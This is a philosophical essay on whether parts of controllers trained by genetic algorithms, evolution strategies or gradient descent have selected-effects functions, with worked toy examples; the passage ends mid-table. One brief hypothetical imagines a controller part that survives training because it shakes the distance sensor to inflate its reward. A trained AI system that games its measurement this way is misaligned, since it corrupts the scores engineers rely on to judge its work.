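# Selected-effects functions from genetic algorithms through evolution strategies to gradient descent

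## Selected-effects functions and the question they raise for search algorithms

In the philosophy of biology, the selected-effects theory holds that a trait's function is the past effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. Philosophers developed the theory for organisms and their parts, but other processes besides natural selection also produce well-fitted things by trying things and keeping what works, and engineers now run many such processes on computers.

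Suppose a walking robot is controlled by a network that turns sensor readings into motor commands and has several thousand adjustable numbers, none of them set by hand. One cluster of connections corrects the stride when the body lurches, and if an engineer switches the cluster off, the robot falls over. Is steadying the robot what the cluster is for, or only something it does? Now suppose two such robots have controllers with exactly the same numbers, produced in different ways. Engineers bred the first controller by running a few hundred candidates, discarding those that walked badly and filling the next generation with slightly altered copies of the rest. They trained the second by gradient descent, which works on a single network and calculates which way to nudge each number to reduce the error. Could the cluster be for steadying in one robot and for nothing in the other?

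This is possible on the selected-effects theory, because a thing's function there depends on its history, but anyone who thinks function depends on what a thing can do now will call it impossible.

### Why a trait is there, and how it can fail

In *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, Garson reports that when he asks biologists what functions are, they often reply that a trait's function is just what it does. This reply has two problems. Noses hold up glasses, but nobody thinks that is what noses are for. And a stomach shut down by a drug overdose still has the function of digesting food, although it cannot digest anything.

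A theory of function must make sense of biologists' practice of citing functions to explain why a trait is there. It must also allow for malfunction, where a trait has a function but fails to perform it. Philosophers call these the teleological and normative sides of function. Garson, in a later defence of the selected-effects theory, uses "normative" to mean only that malfunction is possible.

Biologists have proposed several explanations for why zebras have stripes. Darwin rejected camouflage on the grounds that stripes give no protection on an open plain. Others have suggested that stripes cool the animal or draw the herd together. Tim Caro and his colleagues think that stripes deter biting flies, notably the tsetse, which avoids landing on striped surfaces. Theirs is now the leading hypothesis, though it remains contested. All these explanations raise the same puzzle. Stripes have to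 exist before they can deter a fly, so how can something that stripes do explain why there are stripes?

A trait's effects can explain why the trait exists now, without causation running backwards in time, if those effects occurred in earlier generations. Stripes on earlier zebras deterred flies, so those zebras left more offspring than plainer ones, and zebras have stripes today as a result. This history also distinguishes functions from side effects. Stripes entertain safari guests too, but that is a side effect because it played no part in why zebras have stripes today.

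Garson qualifies this kind of explanation in two ways that matter for trained systems. First, the history of selection is only part of the causal story. Second, it explains a fact about a population, such as why stripes occur among zebras at more than zero frequency. In his view, development and inheritance explain why one particular zebra has stripes. Selection can change the frequency of a trait when a few hundred controllers are bred, but there is no obvious frequency to change when gradient descent trains one network, so a defender of functions there has to find something else for the past effect to explain.

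The selected-effects account can explain malfunction with almost no further assumptions. A trait's function depends on its history, but its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition, so a trait can have a function it is unable to perform. If a zebra's stripes deter no flies at all, their function is still to deter flies. Similarly, the robot's cluster could keep its function, if it has one, after a damaged sensor has made steadying impossible.

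*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) treats malfunction as the main reason to look to history when defining function. It argues against any theory that derives a thing's function from its present dispositions. Such a theory starts from items that work and then has to account for broken ones, usually by pointing out that they resemble working ones. But resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary. A piece of driftwood may look very like an oar without being one, and a can opener of an entirely new design is still a can opener even if it never opens a can. The theory also can't rely on typical members of the kind succeeding, since a typical mating display may well attract no mate.

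A defender of dispositions can appeal to what the item would do under normal conditions, but Millikan asks what makes conditions normal. Average conditions across the universe are close to empty space. If the average is over mice, throwing every mouse but one into outer space would change what counts as normal for the mouse left behind. If normal conditions are those in which the item works properly, the account is circular. She concludes that the relevant conditions are roughly those in which the mouse's ancestors found themselves when their dispositions helped them survive. The same difficulty arises for a controller. Its steadying cluster works on a firm floor and fails on ice, and deciding whether the failure on ice is a malfunction requires a reason to treat one surface as the normal one. The training conditions are the natural candidate for normal conditions.

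*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) defends a rival sense of "function", which philosophers now call causal-role function. In this sense, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever the part's origin. The cluster has the causal-role function of steadying in both robots, so the dispute is only about the historical sense.

### The standard form of the theory

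The theory descends from a 1973 paper by Larry Wright, who proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credited that paper with reorienting the whole debate and described much of the later work as refining Wright's idea, though he noted that several of the philosophers who did that work resisted the description. One of them, Millikan, denies any overlap between her analysis and Wright's, because Wright refused to read "because it does Z" as "because earlier things like it did Z". She objects that he never explains how a present truth about X could cause X's present existence.

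In its standard form, the theory bases functions on past effects. On Millikan's account, a bodily organ's proper function is roughly something the organ's ancestors did that helped spread the genes responsible for it, and so helps explain why the organ exists. (Her full definition is based on copying, and it also lets a thing get a function from whatever produced it.) Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defends the shorter formula that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023), but call it the most widely accepted historical account of function.

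Most versions add that the selection must be recent. Without that condition, the wings of an ostrich would still be for flying. A trait that has only just appeared by mutation has no function yet, however useful it is, because it has no history of selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon list this among the standard objections. In a search algorithm, then, a useful change to a controller is an accident when it first appears, and it can acquire a function only afterwards, through whatever makes it stay.

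The theory's two founders, Neander and Millikan, disagree about what sort of claim they are making. Neander analyzes the concept that biologists use, while Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like "water is H2O", of what ordinary talk of functions refers to. Critics have long objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. This does not count against a theoretical definition, since people were familiar with water long before they knew any chemistry. A theoretical definition also means that nobody can settle the case of the two robots by asking how engineers talk. The answer depends on whether gradient descent is the same kind of process as the one that produced hearts and stripes. Garson's wording of the traditional theory leaves this possibility open, because he allows selection "by natural selection or some comparable selection process." The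 question about algorithms therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as "comparable".

Millikan accepts a strange consequence of this view. If an accident assembled a perfect duplicate of you, its heart would pump, but pumping would not be the heart's function, because the heart would lack the right kind of history. For the same reason, nothing in the duplicate's body could be defective. She answers the objection that the heart plainly has a purpose by pointing out that fool's gold plainly looks like gold. She adds that in the actual world nothing so intricate and well fitted to its tasks arises without that history, so present abilities are an infallible sign of function even though they are not what gives a thing its function.

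Trained networks raise a difficulty for that last claim. A controller trained by gradient descent is intricate and well fitted to its task, and it is not a cosmic accident. Either gradient descent supplies the right kind of history, or the controller's parts get their functions in some other way, perhaps from the people who built it, or the sign is fallible.

### Selection for and selection of

Selection that favours one trait also carries along the traits that occur with it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this in 1984 with a child's toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the toy as a closed cylinder with three levels, separated by two perforated layers, the lower of which has smaller holes. If you drop in balls of three sizes and shake the cylinder, only the small ones reach the bottom. If all the small balls, and no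 others, are green (Artiga makes them red), then everything at the bottom is both small and green. There has been selection *of* green balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because the balls got through the holes by being small, not by being green.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the cause. We can usually tell the two apart with a pair of counterfactuals. A ball that was green but not small would have stayed up, and a ball that was small but not green would have fallen through. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy, but a heavy coat that wasn't warm would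 not have helped the bear.

A feature's function is the effect it was selected for. A feature that persists only because it accompanies a favoured one is a hitchhiker, and persisting in this way does not give it a function. Suppose that in the bred robots the numbers that steady the stride also make one motor hum. Every surviving controller makes the motor hum, but humming is not a function of any part of the controller, because the numbers were selected for steadying the stride.

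Jerry Fodor denied that there are facts of this kind in nature. He argued that selection has no intentions and that there are no general laws about which traits are advantageous, so nothing could make it true that selection was for one of two traits that always occur together. Sober replied that these facts are ordinary causal ones. Fodor had conceded that the toy's mechanism determines that it selects for shape or size rather than colour, and if a mechanism can determine this in a toy, mechanisms can also determine it in nature. The reply is even stronger for search algorithms. A biologist has to reconstruct what happened to ancestral zebras, whereas an engineer who has kept the code and the random seeds can remove the hum, leave the steadying unchanged and run the whole search again.

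The test could be misused to conclude that every part of every trained system has the same function, raising the score, which would make the theory useless for machines. The reasoning would be that if steadying had not raised the robot's score, the cluster would not have lasted, and if something else had raised the score, that would have lasted instead. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths considered the biological version, in which every trait is for enhancing fitness. They answered that "warm" and "fitness-enhancing" describe a bear's coat at different levels and do not compete, so there can be selection for both. Artiga rejects their account of levels because a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, whereas a ball cannot be green without being coloured. The dispute matters a good deal for theories of mental content, which need a single answer. An account of functions does not need one,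 since steadying was how the cluster raised the score and both descriptions belong to the same causal history.

### Not good, not wanted, not in anyone's mind

On the selected-effects theory, an effect can be a function without being good and without anyone wanting it or having it in mind. Garson notes that the parasite that causes sleeping sickness has a coat of proteins whose function is to hide it from its host's immune system. On his view, functions are as independent of people's values and goals as mass or gravity is. Minds may take part in the selection, as when peahens choose mates or breeders choose dogs, but the function then depends on what the choosing did, not on what anyone now thinks of the result.

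An engineer who rewards a robot for distance covered may never think about balance, but a cluster in the controller can still have the function of steadying the robot. A part can also have a function the engineer doesn't want. If part of the controller survived because it shook the distance sensor and so raised the reading, its function is to shake the sensor.

### The vocabulary of search

A controller's adjustable numbers are its *parameters*, and training is a search for good values of them. Success in the search is measured by either a *reward*, which is a score to raise, such as metres walked, or a *loss*, which is an error to lower, such as the gap between the network's output and the correct one.

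The remaining terms come from biology. *Variation* means that candidates differ from one another. *Heredity* means that new candidates resemble old ones because they came from them. A *population*, in the loosest sense, is a set of candidates that exist side by side; many philosophers also require that the members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. All three occur together in a herd of zebras, so proponents of the traditional theory had little reason to ask which of them functions depend on. Search algorithms can have some of these without the others. A search can have variation with hardly any competition, or keep a single candidate and never breed, and gradient descent need not try out a variant to take a step.

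There are four main views of what a part needs to have a function. Millikan and others in the traditional camp require copying, so a part has a function of its own only if it descends from earlier parts that did the same thing and were copied because they did it. Garson instead requires a population whose members multiply or outlast one another while drawing on common resources. A more permissive view does not require a population either, and holds that a part has a function whenever it persists because of something it did. The last view builds on John Matthewson's argument that populations come in degrees. It holds that functions also come in degrees, so the steadying cluster might have its function more fully in the bred robot than in the other robot.

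## Six algorithms from breeding populations to gradient steps

To apply these four views to an algorithm, we need to know exactly how it gets from one set of parameters to the next, and its name is a poor guide. Engineers call several quite different procedures "evolution strategies", and in the kind they mostly use on large networks today, no variant ever becomes a parent.

Six algorithms cover the range from breeding to gradient descent. The order below follows what they leave out, not when people invented them.

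A real controller has thousands of parameters, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a controller consists of the numbers x and y and earns the reward

R = −(x − 2)² − (y − 1)²

The highest possible reward is 0, at the point (2, 1). The search starts from a parent at (0, 0), which scores −5. Each of its four variants differs from it by 0.1 in one coordinate.

| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
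| (0.1, 0) | −4.61 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −5.41 |
| (0, 0.1) | −4.81 |
| (0, −0.1) | −5.21 |

Two variants beat the parent and two do worse. Real searches usually change every parameter at once by random amounts, but using the same four variants throughout makes the algorithms easy to compare. In the formulas, θ is the list of parameters, ε is a list of random numbers of the same length (usually from a bell curve centred on zero), σ is the size of the perturbation, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the parent moves.

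### Breeding, with and without crossover

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates. In each generation the program scores all of them and picks parents, favouring high scorers. It then builds each child by *crossover*, which takes some parameters from one parent and the rest from another, and finally mutates the child with small random changes. The children form the next population. For parents a and b, the rule for the j-th parameter of a child is

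childⱼ = (aⱼ or bⱼ, at random) + σεⱼ

The best two variants in the example are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Without mutation, a child that inherits x from the first and y from the second lands on (0.1, 0.1) and scores −4.42, better than either parent. A child that inherits x from the second and y from the first lands on (0, 0), where the search began.

Crossover also puts each parameter into new combinations. If a useless number sits next to a useful one in a successful parent, some children will inherit the useful number without the useless one, so a hitchhiker can stop spreading with the useful number.

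Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, dropped crossover for the sake of simplicity and tested what remained on large networks. Their program scored a population of N networks and let only the top T have offspring. To fill the next generation it picked one of those T at random, copied it and added noise, and it did this N − 1 times:

θ′ = θ + σε

The last place went to an exact copy of the best network, a practice called *elitism*. For Atari video games, they used 1,000 offspring plus the elite, with 20 possible parents. Luck affects game scores, so they ran each of the ten best networks another 30 times before choosing the elite. The networks had over four million parameters, the largest anyone had evolved with a simple genetic algorithm at the time.

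In the example, keeping the best gives (0.1, 0), which is both the elite and a parent of the next generation. The search can still reach (0.1, 0.1), but only if mutation happens to make the change in y in a descendant of (0.1, 0), because without crossover that descendant cannot inherit the change from the other variant. Removing crossover therefore removes the mixing of separate lines of descent but keeps copying, competition and the promotion of winners.

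Such and colleagues recorded each network as a list of *seeds*, the starting numbers for a random-number generator, with one seed for the founder and one for every mutation in its line of descent. The generator always produces the same noise from the same seed, so a few thousand bytes were enough to rebuild four million parameters. Because the list is a complete pedigree, an engineer can rebuild any ancestor from it, which is convenient for a historical theory of function.

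They also compared the genetic algorithm with random search, which generates networks at random and reports the best, to check whether breeding helped. The genetic algorithm scored higher on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. But random search also did surprisingly well. In the game Frostbite, the player jumps back and forth across moving ice floes to build an igloo and then goes inside. In under an hour, random search found a network that did all this and scored 3,620. DQN, a well-known gradient-based method, averaged 797 after a week or more of training. The random network's median score over 200 new test games was 3,170, so its high score wasn't just luck in one game.

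That network had no ancestors. The researchers picked it out of a great many, but only after all its parts were in place, so nothing the parts did explains why they are there. On the selected-effects theory, they therefore have no functions. The network is a small, real case similar to Millikan's accidental duplicate, and it counts slightly against her assurance that well-fitted things don't in fact arise without the right history. It counts only slightly because building a pixelated igloo is far less intricate than pumping blood.

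### Keep-if-better search

Evolution strategies began as rules for adjusting physical objects. Students at the Technical University of Berlin, including Ingo Rechenberg, wanted to find good shapes by experiment. According to *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002), they had only two rules. The first was to change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. The second was to keep the new settings if the device was no worse, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

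The decisive test, in June 1964, used a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. The aim was to reduce drag, and the best shape was flat. A method that adjusted one joint at a time and a stepwise gradient method both got stuck with the plate folded into an S, but the random rules did not. Rechenberg (2000) recalled that in the first experiment the plate was effectively flat after 300 generations, including a long stretch without progress, and that other runs needed only about 200.

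On a computer the procedure is

θ′ = θ + σε
if R(θ′) ≥ R(θ), replace θ with θ′; otherwise keep θ

*Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes the full version, in which the program also adjusts σ. The "(1+1)" means one parent and one offspring. The program lengthens its steps after each success and shortens them after each failure. To hold the success rate at the usual target of one in five, one success has to lengthen the steps by as much as four failures shorten them.

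In the example, a step moves the search to (0.1, 0) if that variant comes up. If the variant is (−0.1, 0), the score falls to −5.41, so the parent stays at (0, 0).

This algorithm has no population. Each variant competes only with its parent, and only one of the two survives, so no controller ever has two surviving descendants at once. The trait frequencies in Garson's account can therefore only be zero or one.

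It is also unclear whether anything reproduces. Beyer and Schwefel say that an offspring produced without recombination starts as a copy of its parent. On that description, the search is a line of descent in which children sometimes replace their parents. But the Berlin experiment had only one plate, which the experimenter bent into a new shape and bent back if the drag rose. It is at least as natural to say that the one plate changed and kept some of the changes. The formula is the same either way, so anyone who thinks functions require copying has to decide whether the two descriptions really differ.

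Two features of the acceptance test matter for the distinction between selection for a trait and selection of it. First, only the order of the scores counts, as Glasmachers emphasises, so the size of a variant's advantage makes no difference. Second, a variant that ties with its parent replaces it, though a stricter version of the test would require a higher score. A change that doesn't affect the reward can therefore enter the controller and stay without having been selected for anything.

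Later evolution strategies brought populations back. In one family, several parents produce a larger number of offspring, and the program picks the next parents from the offspring alone, discarding the old parents even if they were better. Beyer and Schwefel point out that if there are only as many offspring as parents, every offspring becomes a parent, so the scores have no influence and the population wanders at random. Such a population still has copying, inheritance and variation, but no selection.

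### The aggregated update

Older evolution strategies keep the best candidates and discard the rest. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, proposed using all the candidates. Their method maintains a *search distribution* from one round to the next instead of a population. A search distribution is a rule for drawing candidates, such as a normal distribution centred at θ with its width set by σ. The method aims to shift this distribution to raise the average reward of the candidates drawn from it.

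Call that average J(θ), and let π(z | θ) be the probability density of drawing candidate z. A standard identity turns the slope of J into something the program can estimate from samples:

∇J(θ) = average of R(z) · ∇ log π(z | θ)

The factor ∇ log π(z | θ) is the direction in which to move the cloud to make z a likelier draw. The formula weights each such direction by the reward that z earned. For a bell-shaped cloud, where z = θ + σε, the factor works out to ε/σ. Averaging over n actual draws then gives the rule that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used to train game-playing and walking networks:

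θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Wierstra and colleagues also adapt the width of the search distribution and correct the step for how that distribution is parameterized, while Salimans and colleagues keep the width fixed and move only the centre.

In the example, the average score is −5.01, and the four variants score +0.40, −0.40, +0.20 and −0.20 relative to it. The best variant, (0.1, 0), moves the parent to the right. The worst, (−0.1, 0), lies to the left but has a negative weight, so it moves the parent to the right by the same amount. The two variants in y both move the parent up, each by half that amount. The sum of these four moves points along (4, 2).

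The formula itself gives (2, 1), half that length, because each variant changes only one of the two numbers. Adjusting the learning rate can make up for the difference. With α at 0.05, the parent moves to (0.1, 0.05), which is 0.025 times (4, 2). This new point, which no variant ever occupied, scores about −4.51.

Salimans and colleagues used ranks instead of raw scores to limit the influence of outliers. In the example, evenly spaced ranks would tilt the step towards (3, 1). Programs for language models usually convert the scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each score is above or below the average. This keeps the step's direction at (4, 2).

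The aggregated update restores the comparison among many variants that keep-if-better search had given up. The best variant gets a larger weight than the second best, but neither becomes the next parent. The algorithm discards the walking controllers it has scored and keeps a new parent controller that may never have been run. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) had to add an extra evaluation to every round to track the parent's own reward during training, because the algorithm scores only variants.

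The parent can improve even if no variant beats it. Salimans and colleagues thought it crucial that perturbations sometimes produce better individuals, but Dailey and colleagues found language models that kept improving while every variant scored below the parent.

The toy reward shows how this can happen. Suppose the parent is at (1.96, 0.98), close to the peak, where it scores −0.0020. Changing either number by 0.1 overshoots the peak or moves away from it. The variants to the right, left, above and below score −0.0040, −0.0200, −0.0080 and −0.0160, so keep-if-better search would reject all four. But the right variant scores better than the left, and the upper better than the lower, so the aggregated update still points up and to the right. Moving by 0.025 times the slope takes the parent to (1.962, 0.981) and improves its score to about −0.0018.

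Dailey and colleagues also tried updating the model with only the best of 30 variants, after shrinking its perturbation to the size of a normal step. The model improved, but less than with the aggregated update, so the other 29 variants had also carried information.

### Pseudo-offspring and networks altered in place

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the variants in this kind of search *pseudo-offspring*. Ordinary offspring in an evolutionary algorithm reproduce to form the next generation, whereas the program merges all the pseudo-offspring into a single new point and then draws a fresh set around it. Zhang and colleagues remark that nothing in nature mates hundreds or thousands of individuals at once.

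Writing out where the final parameters come from makes the contrast exact. For a mutation-only genetic algorithm,

final θ = founder + σ × (the mutations in the winner's own line of descent)

For an evolution strategy with an aggregated update, where N is the number of variants per round and Zᵢ is a variant's z-score,

final θ = start + (α/N) × (the sum of Zᵢεᵢ over every variant ever scored)

Dailey and colleagues trained a language model for 500 rounds, with 30 variants per round. Practically all of those 15,000 variants left some trace in the final network, and those that scored below average did so with their signs reversed. In a genetic algorithm, variants that aren't selected leave no trace.

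Applying the method to a language model is difficult in practice because the model has billions of parameters, and 30 altered copies would take up a great deal of memory. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, instead alter one network in place. For each of the 30 variants, the program generates noise from a seed and adds it to the network's parameters one layer at a time. It runs the altered network on a set of tasks and records the reward. Then it resets the random number generator to the same seed, generates the same noise again, and subtracts it to restore the parent network before moving to the next seed.

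Once the program has all 30 scores, it regenerates each perturbation a third time and adds it permanently, scaled by its z-score. This requires only enough extra memory for one layer. To save time, engineers can spread the seeds over several processors, each with its own copy of the parent, without changing the result.

Evolution strategies are now an established way to train language models, alongside gradient-based methods. *DART-ES* (2026) builds on the method from *Evolution Strategies at Scale* and weights problems according to their difficulty. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares models trained with evolution strategies and models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. Population sizes vary widely. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 variants per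 step, and also rebuilt the noise on demand instead of storing it.

These variants are pseudo-offspring because no later network descends from any one of them in particular. Their brief existence is not the reason, nor is the lack of a separate network to embody each one. The networks of Such and colleagues also existed only as lists of seeds between evaluations, yet they had real descendants. The plate in the Berlin wind tunnel was a single object altered in place, and a successful shape stayed.

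### Slopes from paired perturbations

Another way to use variants is to treat them purely as measurements. Move the parameters a small distance c in some direction Δ, then the same distance the opposite way, and compare the two scores:

slope = [R(θ + cΔ) − R(θ − cΔ)] / 2c
θ ← θ + α · slope · Δ

When Δ changes one parameter at a time, engineers call this a *finite-difference* estimate. In the example, the two variants in x differ by 0.80 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is 4. The two in y differ by 0.40 over the same distance, so the slope is 2. The estimate is (4, 2), and a step size of 0.025 again lands on (0.1, 0.05).

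The drawback is that every parameter needs two runs, so a model with eight billion parameters would have to run sixteen billion times before taking a single step. In 1992 J. C. Spall published simultaneous perturbation, a method that changes all the parameters at once in a random direction and so needs only two runs per step.

A single estimate of this kind can be far from the true slope. Suppose the random direction raises x and y together. The two variants are then (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), with scores of −4.42 and −5.62, and the method returns (6, 6). If the direction raises x and lowers y, it returns (2, −2). The two directions are equally likely, and their estimates average to the true slope, (4, 2), so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. Sarkar and colleagues describe how other researchers have used an estimator with one direction and two runs per update to fine-tune language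 models without needing much memory.

Simultaneous perturbation differs little from the modern evolution strategy. Salimans and colleagues also used perturbations in opposite pairs, and they note that their estimator is called simultaneous perturbation in another literature. As σ gets smaller, their method comes closer to measuring slopes. The two methods differ mainly in how many directions the program compares before it moves. With a single pair, the program takes one reading on each side of its current position, and there is no field of competitors.

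Random variation has also become optional. Simultaneous perturbation uses it to reduce the number of runs, but the finite-difference version varies the parameters one at a time in a fixed order, without randomness. It still has to run variants, and it uses the worse member of each pair as much as the better one.

### Gradient descent by backpropagation

Gradient descent gets the slope by calculation. If L is the loss, the rule is

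θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

or, for a reward, θ ← θ + α∇R(θ). For the toy reward, school calculus gives a slope of −2(x − 2) in x and −2(y − 1) in y. At (0, 0) these are 4 and 2. A step of 0.025 leads to (0.1, 0.05), the same point that the aggregated update reached after running four variants. This time the program ran none.

Networks are too complicated for anyone to work out the slopes by hand, so programs use *backpropagation*. The program runs the network on an example and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter contributed. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slope for every parameter. An evolution strategy needs only forward passes, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains that it doesn't get exact derivatives.

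The smallest possible version of the steadying cluster is a single connection with strength w. A sensor reports a lurch of 2, the motor responds with 2w, and the correct response would be 3. The loss is (2w − 3)². When w is 1, the response is 2, one short of the target. The loss changes at a rate of −2 for each unit of response, and the response changes at a rate of 2 for each unit of w. Multiplying the two gives −4, so a stronger connection would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.4, the response becomes 2.8, and the loss drops from 1 to 0.04. The program found this change without trying out a slightly stronger or weaker connection.

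The method requires a known slope for every link between the parameters and the loss. In the example, the engineer supplies the correct response, so every slope is known. When a robot earns reward by walking across a real floor, a slope is missing because nobody can differentiate the floor's effect on the robot. Engineers often handle such cases with policy-gradient methods, which sample actions and reinforce those that lead to reward.

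Gradient descent keeps some features of the other algorithms. The current network runs, and its errors determine how it changes. The starting parameters are usually random, and in *stochastic* gradient descent the program computes each step from a random handful of examples. This randomness affects where the search starts and what evidence it uses, but it doesn't produce rival controllers.

The rule also cannot undo a bad step. With a learning rate of 1.1, the toy search would jump from (0, 0) past the peak to (4.4, 2.2), which scores far lower, at −7.2. Keep-if-better search would reject that move. Gradient descent would compute the next slope from there, as would the aggregated update and the paired method in their basic forms. All three make a new set of parameters the parent without first checking its score.

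### Which ingredients remain

The table sets out what happens within a single round of each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Copying | Several variants compared | A winning variant becomes the next parent | Any variant run | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with crossover | Yes, from two parents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutation-only genetic algorithm | Yes, from one parent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
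| Keep-if-better search | Disputable: one altered copy, or one thing that changes | No, one variant against its parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modern evolution strategy | Altered copies of the parent, none of which has offspring | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slopes from paired perturbations | Altered copies of the parent, none of which has offspring | Only the two members of a pair, if there is one direction | No | Yes | Optional |
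| Gradient descent | No | No | No | No | Not among candidates |

Keep-if-better search and the modern evolution strategy each lack an ingredient of natural selection that the other has. In keep-if-better search, each new candidate descends from a single successful individual, but there is no population of competitors. The modern evolution strategy compares many candidates without choosing any one of them as the parent of the next generation. Someone who thinks functions depend on competition among many candidates will therefore find the evolution strategy more like natural selection, while someone who thinks they depend on descent from a successful individual will find keep-if-better search more like it.

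## The view that functions require copying

On the traditional view, a part can have a function of its own only through copying. Breeding plainly involves copying. Whether keep-if-better search, evolution strategies and gradient descent also involve it depends on what counts as a copy, and Millikan gives the most exact account of copying.

### Families of copies

For Millikan, B is a reproduction of A if B resembles A in some respect because A was that way, so that a different A would have led to a correspondingly different B. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, illustrates the definition with photocopies. If the marks on the front of a page had been different, the marks on the copy would have been different too. Marks on the back don't affect the copy, so it reproduces only the front. By the same test, your left arm is not a reproduction of your parents' left arms, because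 you would still have grown one if both of them had lost theirs in childhood.

Your genes are copies of your parents' genes, but your heart is not a copy of their hearts. Items that descend from the same original by copying form what Millikan calls a *reproductively established family*. Genes form a first-order family. Hearts do not copy one another, but they form a higher-order family because copied genes produce them in roughly the same way. Deformed hearts also belong, since the way they are produced need only be roughly the same.

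Bred controllers can belong to either first-order or higher-order families. If the program copies parameters directly, the steadying cluster belongs to a first-order family. Such and colleagues' program copied lists of seeds instead, so the seeds correspond to genes and the cluster belongs to a higher-order family, as a heart does.

Belonging to a family is not enough to give an item a function. On Millikan's definition, an item has F as a *direct proper function* if some of its ancestors did F, if the family's characteristic structure correlated with doing F because it caused F, and if that correlation helps explain why the item exists. The correlation must hold over a set that includes both the ancestors and things without the structure. In the bred robots, earlier clusters steadied the stride, so controllers with the cluster fell over less than those without it, and the program therefore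 copied the steadier controllers more often.

Families also give the theory a type with many instances, which sets a standard that a new instance can fail to meet. If a mutation wrecks the cluster in one newly bred controller, that cluster no longer steadies anything. But it still descends from clusters that did, so the theory counts it as a broken steadying cluster rather than a working cluster of some other kind.

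Neander and Alex Rosenberg used lineages in a similar way to answer a charge of circularity. Bence Nanay had objected that a heart gets its function from what earlier hearts did, but is a heart only because it has that function. They replied that descent identifies the earlier hearts, since your heart belongs to a lineage that includes your mother's. Nanay answered that nobody can trace this lineage without already knowing which of your mother's organs was her heart. His answer has little force for genetic algorithms. The program copies the parameter in position 4,071 to the same position, so an engineer can trace the cluster back to the founder without knowing what it does.

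### Why survival falls short

Without a copying requirement, the theory might imply that anything that helps keep itself going has a function. Evaporation in one year contributes to rain, and so to evaporation in the next, but that is not its function. Millikan's definition excludes the water cycle because later stages of the cycle do not take their features from earlier ones in the way a photocopy takes its features from the original.

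Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, makes a related point about rocks on a beach. Waves wear away the soft rocks and leave the hard ones, but hardness does not have the function of withstanding waves. Kingsbury calls this one-shot sorting. If rocks reproduced, passed on their hardness and left more offspring by lasting longer, a present rock's hardness would have a function, because the rock would be hard as a result of what hardness did for its ancestors. The random search that found a good Frostbite player was also one-shot sorting, because the networks, like the rocks, were not descended from one another.

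Garson considers the restriction to copies arbitrary, since a history of outlasting rivals can also explain why something is there and allow for malfunction. Roloff partly agrees. He even adapts Millikan's definition to things that merely persist, treating a thing's own earlier stages as its "ancestors", and sees no immediate problem with the result. But he objects that such functions explain less. Copying can make a trait more common, while survival alone can only reduce the number of rivals. Survival also preserves nearly everything about the survivor, so it explains why a rock is still here but not why it is hard rather than soft.

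Sober's toy limits what this last argument can prove. The toy sorts balls without copying them, and there is still selection for smallness and not for greenness, so a process without copying can single out one property as the cause of success. But Roloff is right that the sorting explains why the balls at the bottom are small, not why any particular ball is small. He concludes that persistence produces borderline functions at best, though he allows that they may explain enough to be worth having.

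In a 2020 review of Garson's book, Brandon Conley gave another reason to keep the restriction. Garson excludes the rocks by requiring a population, but Conley finds it plausible that the notion of a population depends on reproduction. That would explain why biologists don't put two interacting species into one population. If he is right, a theory that drops copying from its definition of function will still need it to define a population.

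### Copying an array or overwriting it

Kingsbury proposes that B is a copy or descendant of A only if they share some properties, A causes B to exist, and B would have lacked some of those properties if A had lacked them. These conditions don't require high fidelity, which matters here because mutation usually changes every parameter a little. In both genetic algorithms, the copied networks literally meet these conditions, and the programs copy the better networks more often.

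Keep-if-better search resembles Kingsbury's example of a gardener who learns to grow tomatoes. The gardener tries two varieties and keeps the better one, then tries it in more acid and less acid soil, keeps the more acid soil, and finally adds nutrients. Only hypotheses that work give rise to modified versions. Kingsbury allows that this may be selection, but points out that the final hypothesis survives without reproducing, because it passes every test and the gardener never modifies it again. The same happens when keep-if-better search stops. A change that the program accepted early has passed into later controllers because of what it did, and can have a function. A change that it accepted on the last trial has left no copies, so on this view it is useful but has no function.

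All this assumes that the program makes copies. It need not, as two trials from the toy example show.

| Variant | Program that copies | Program that overwrites |
|---|---|---|
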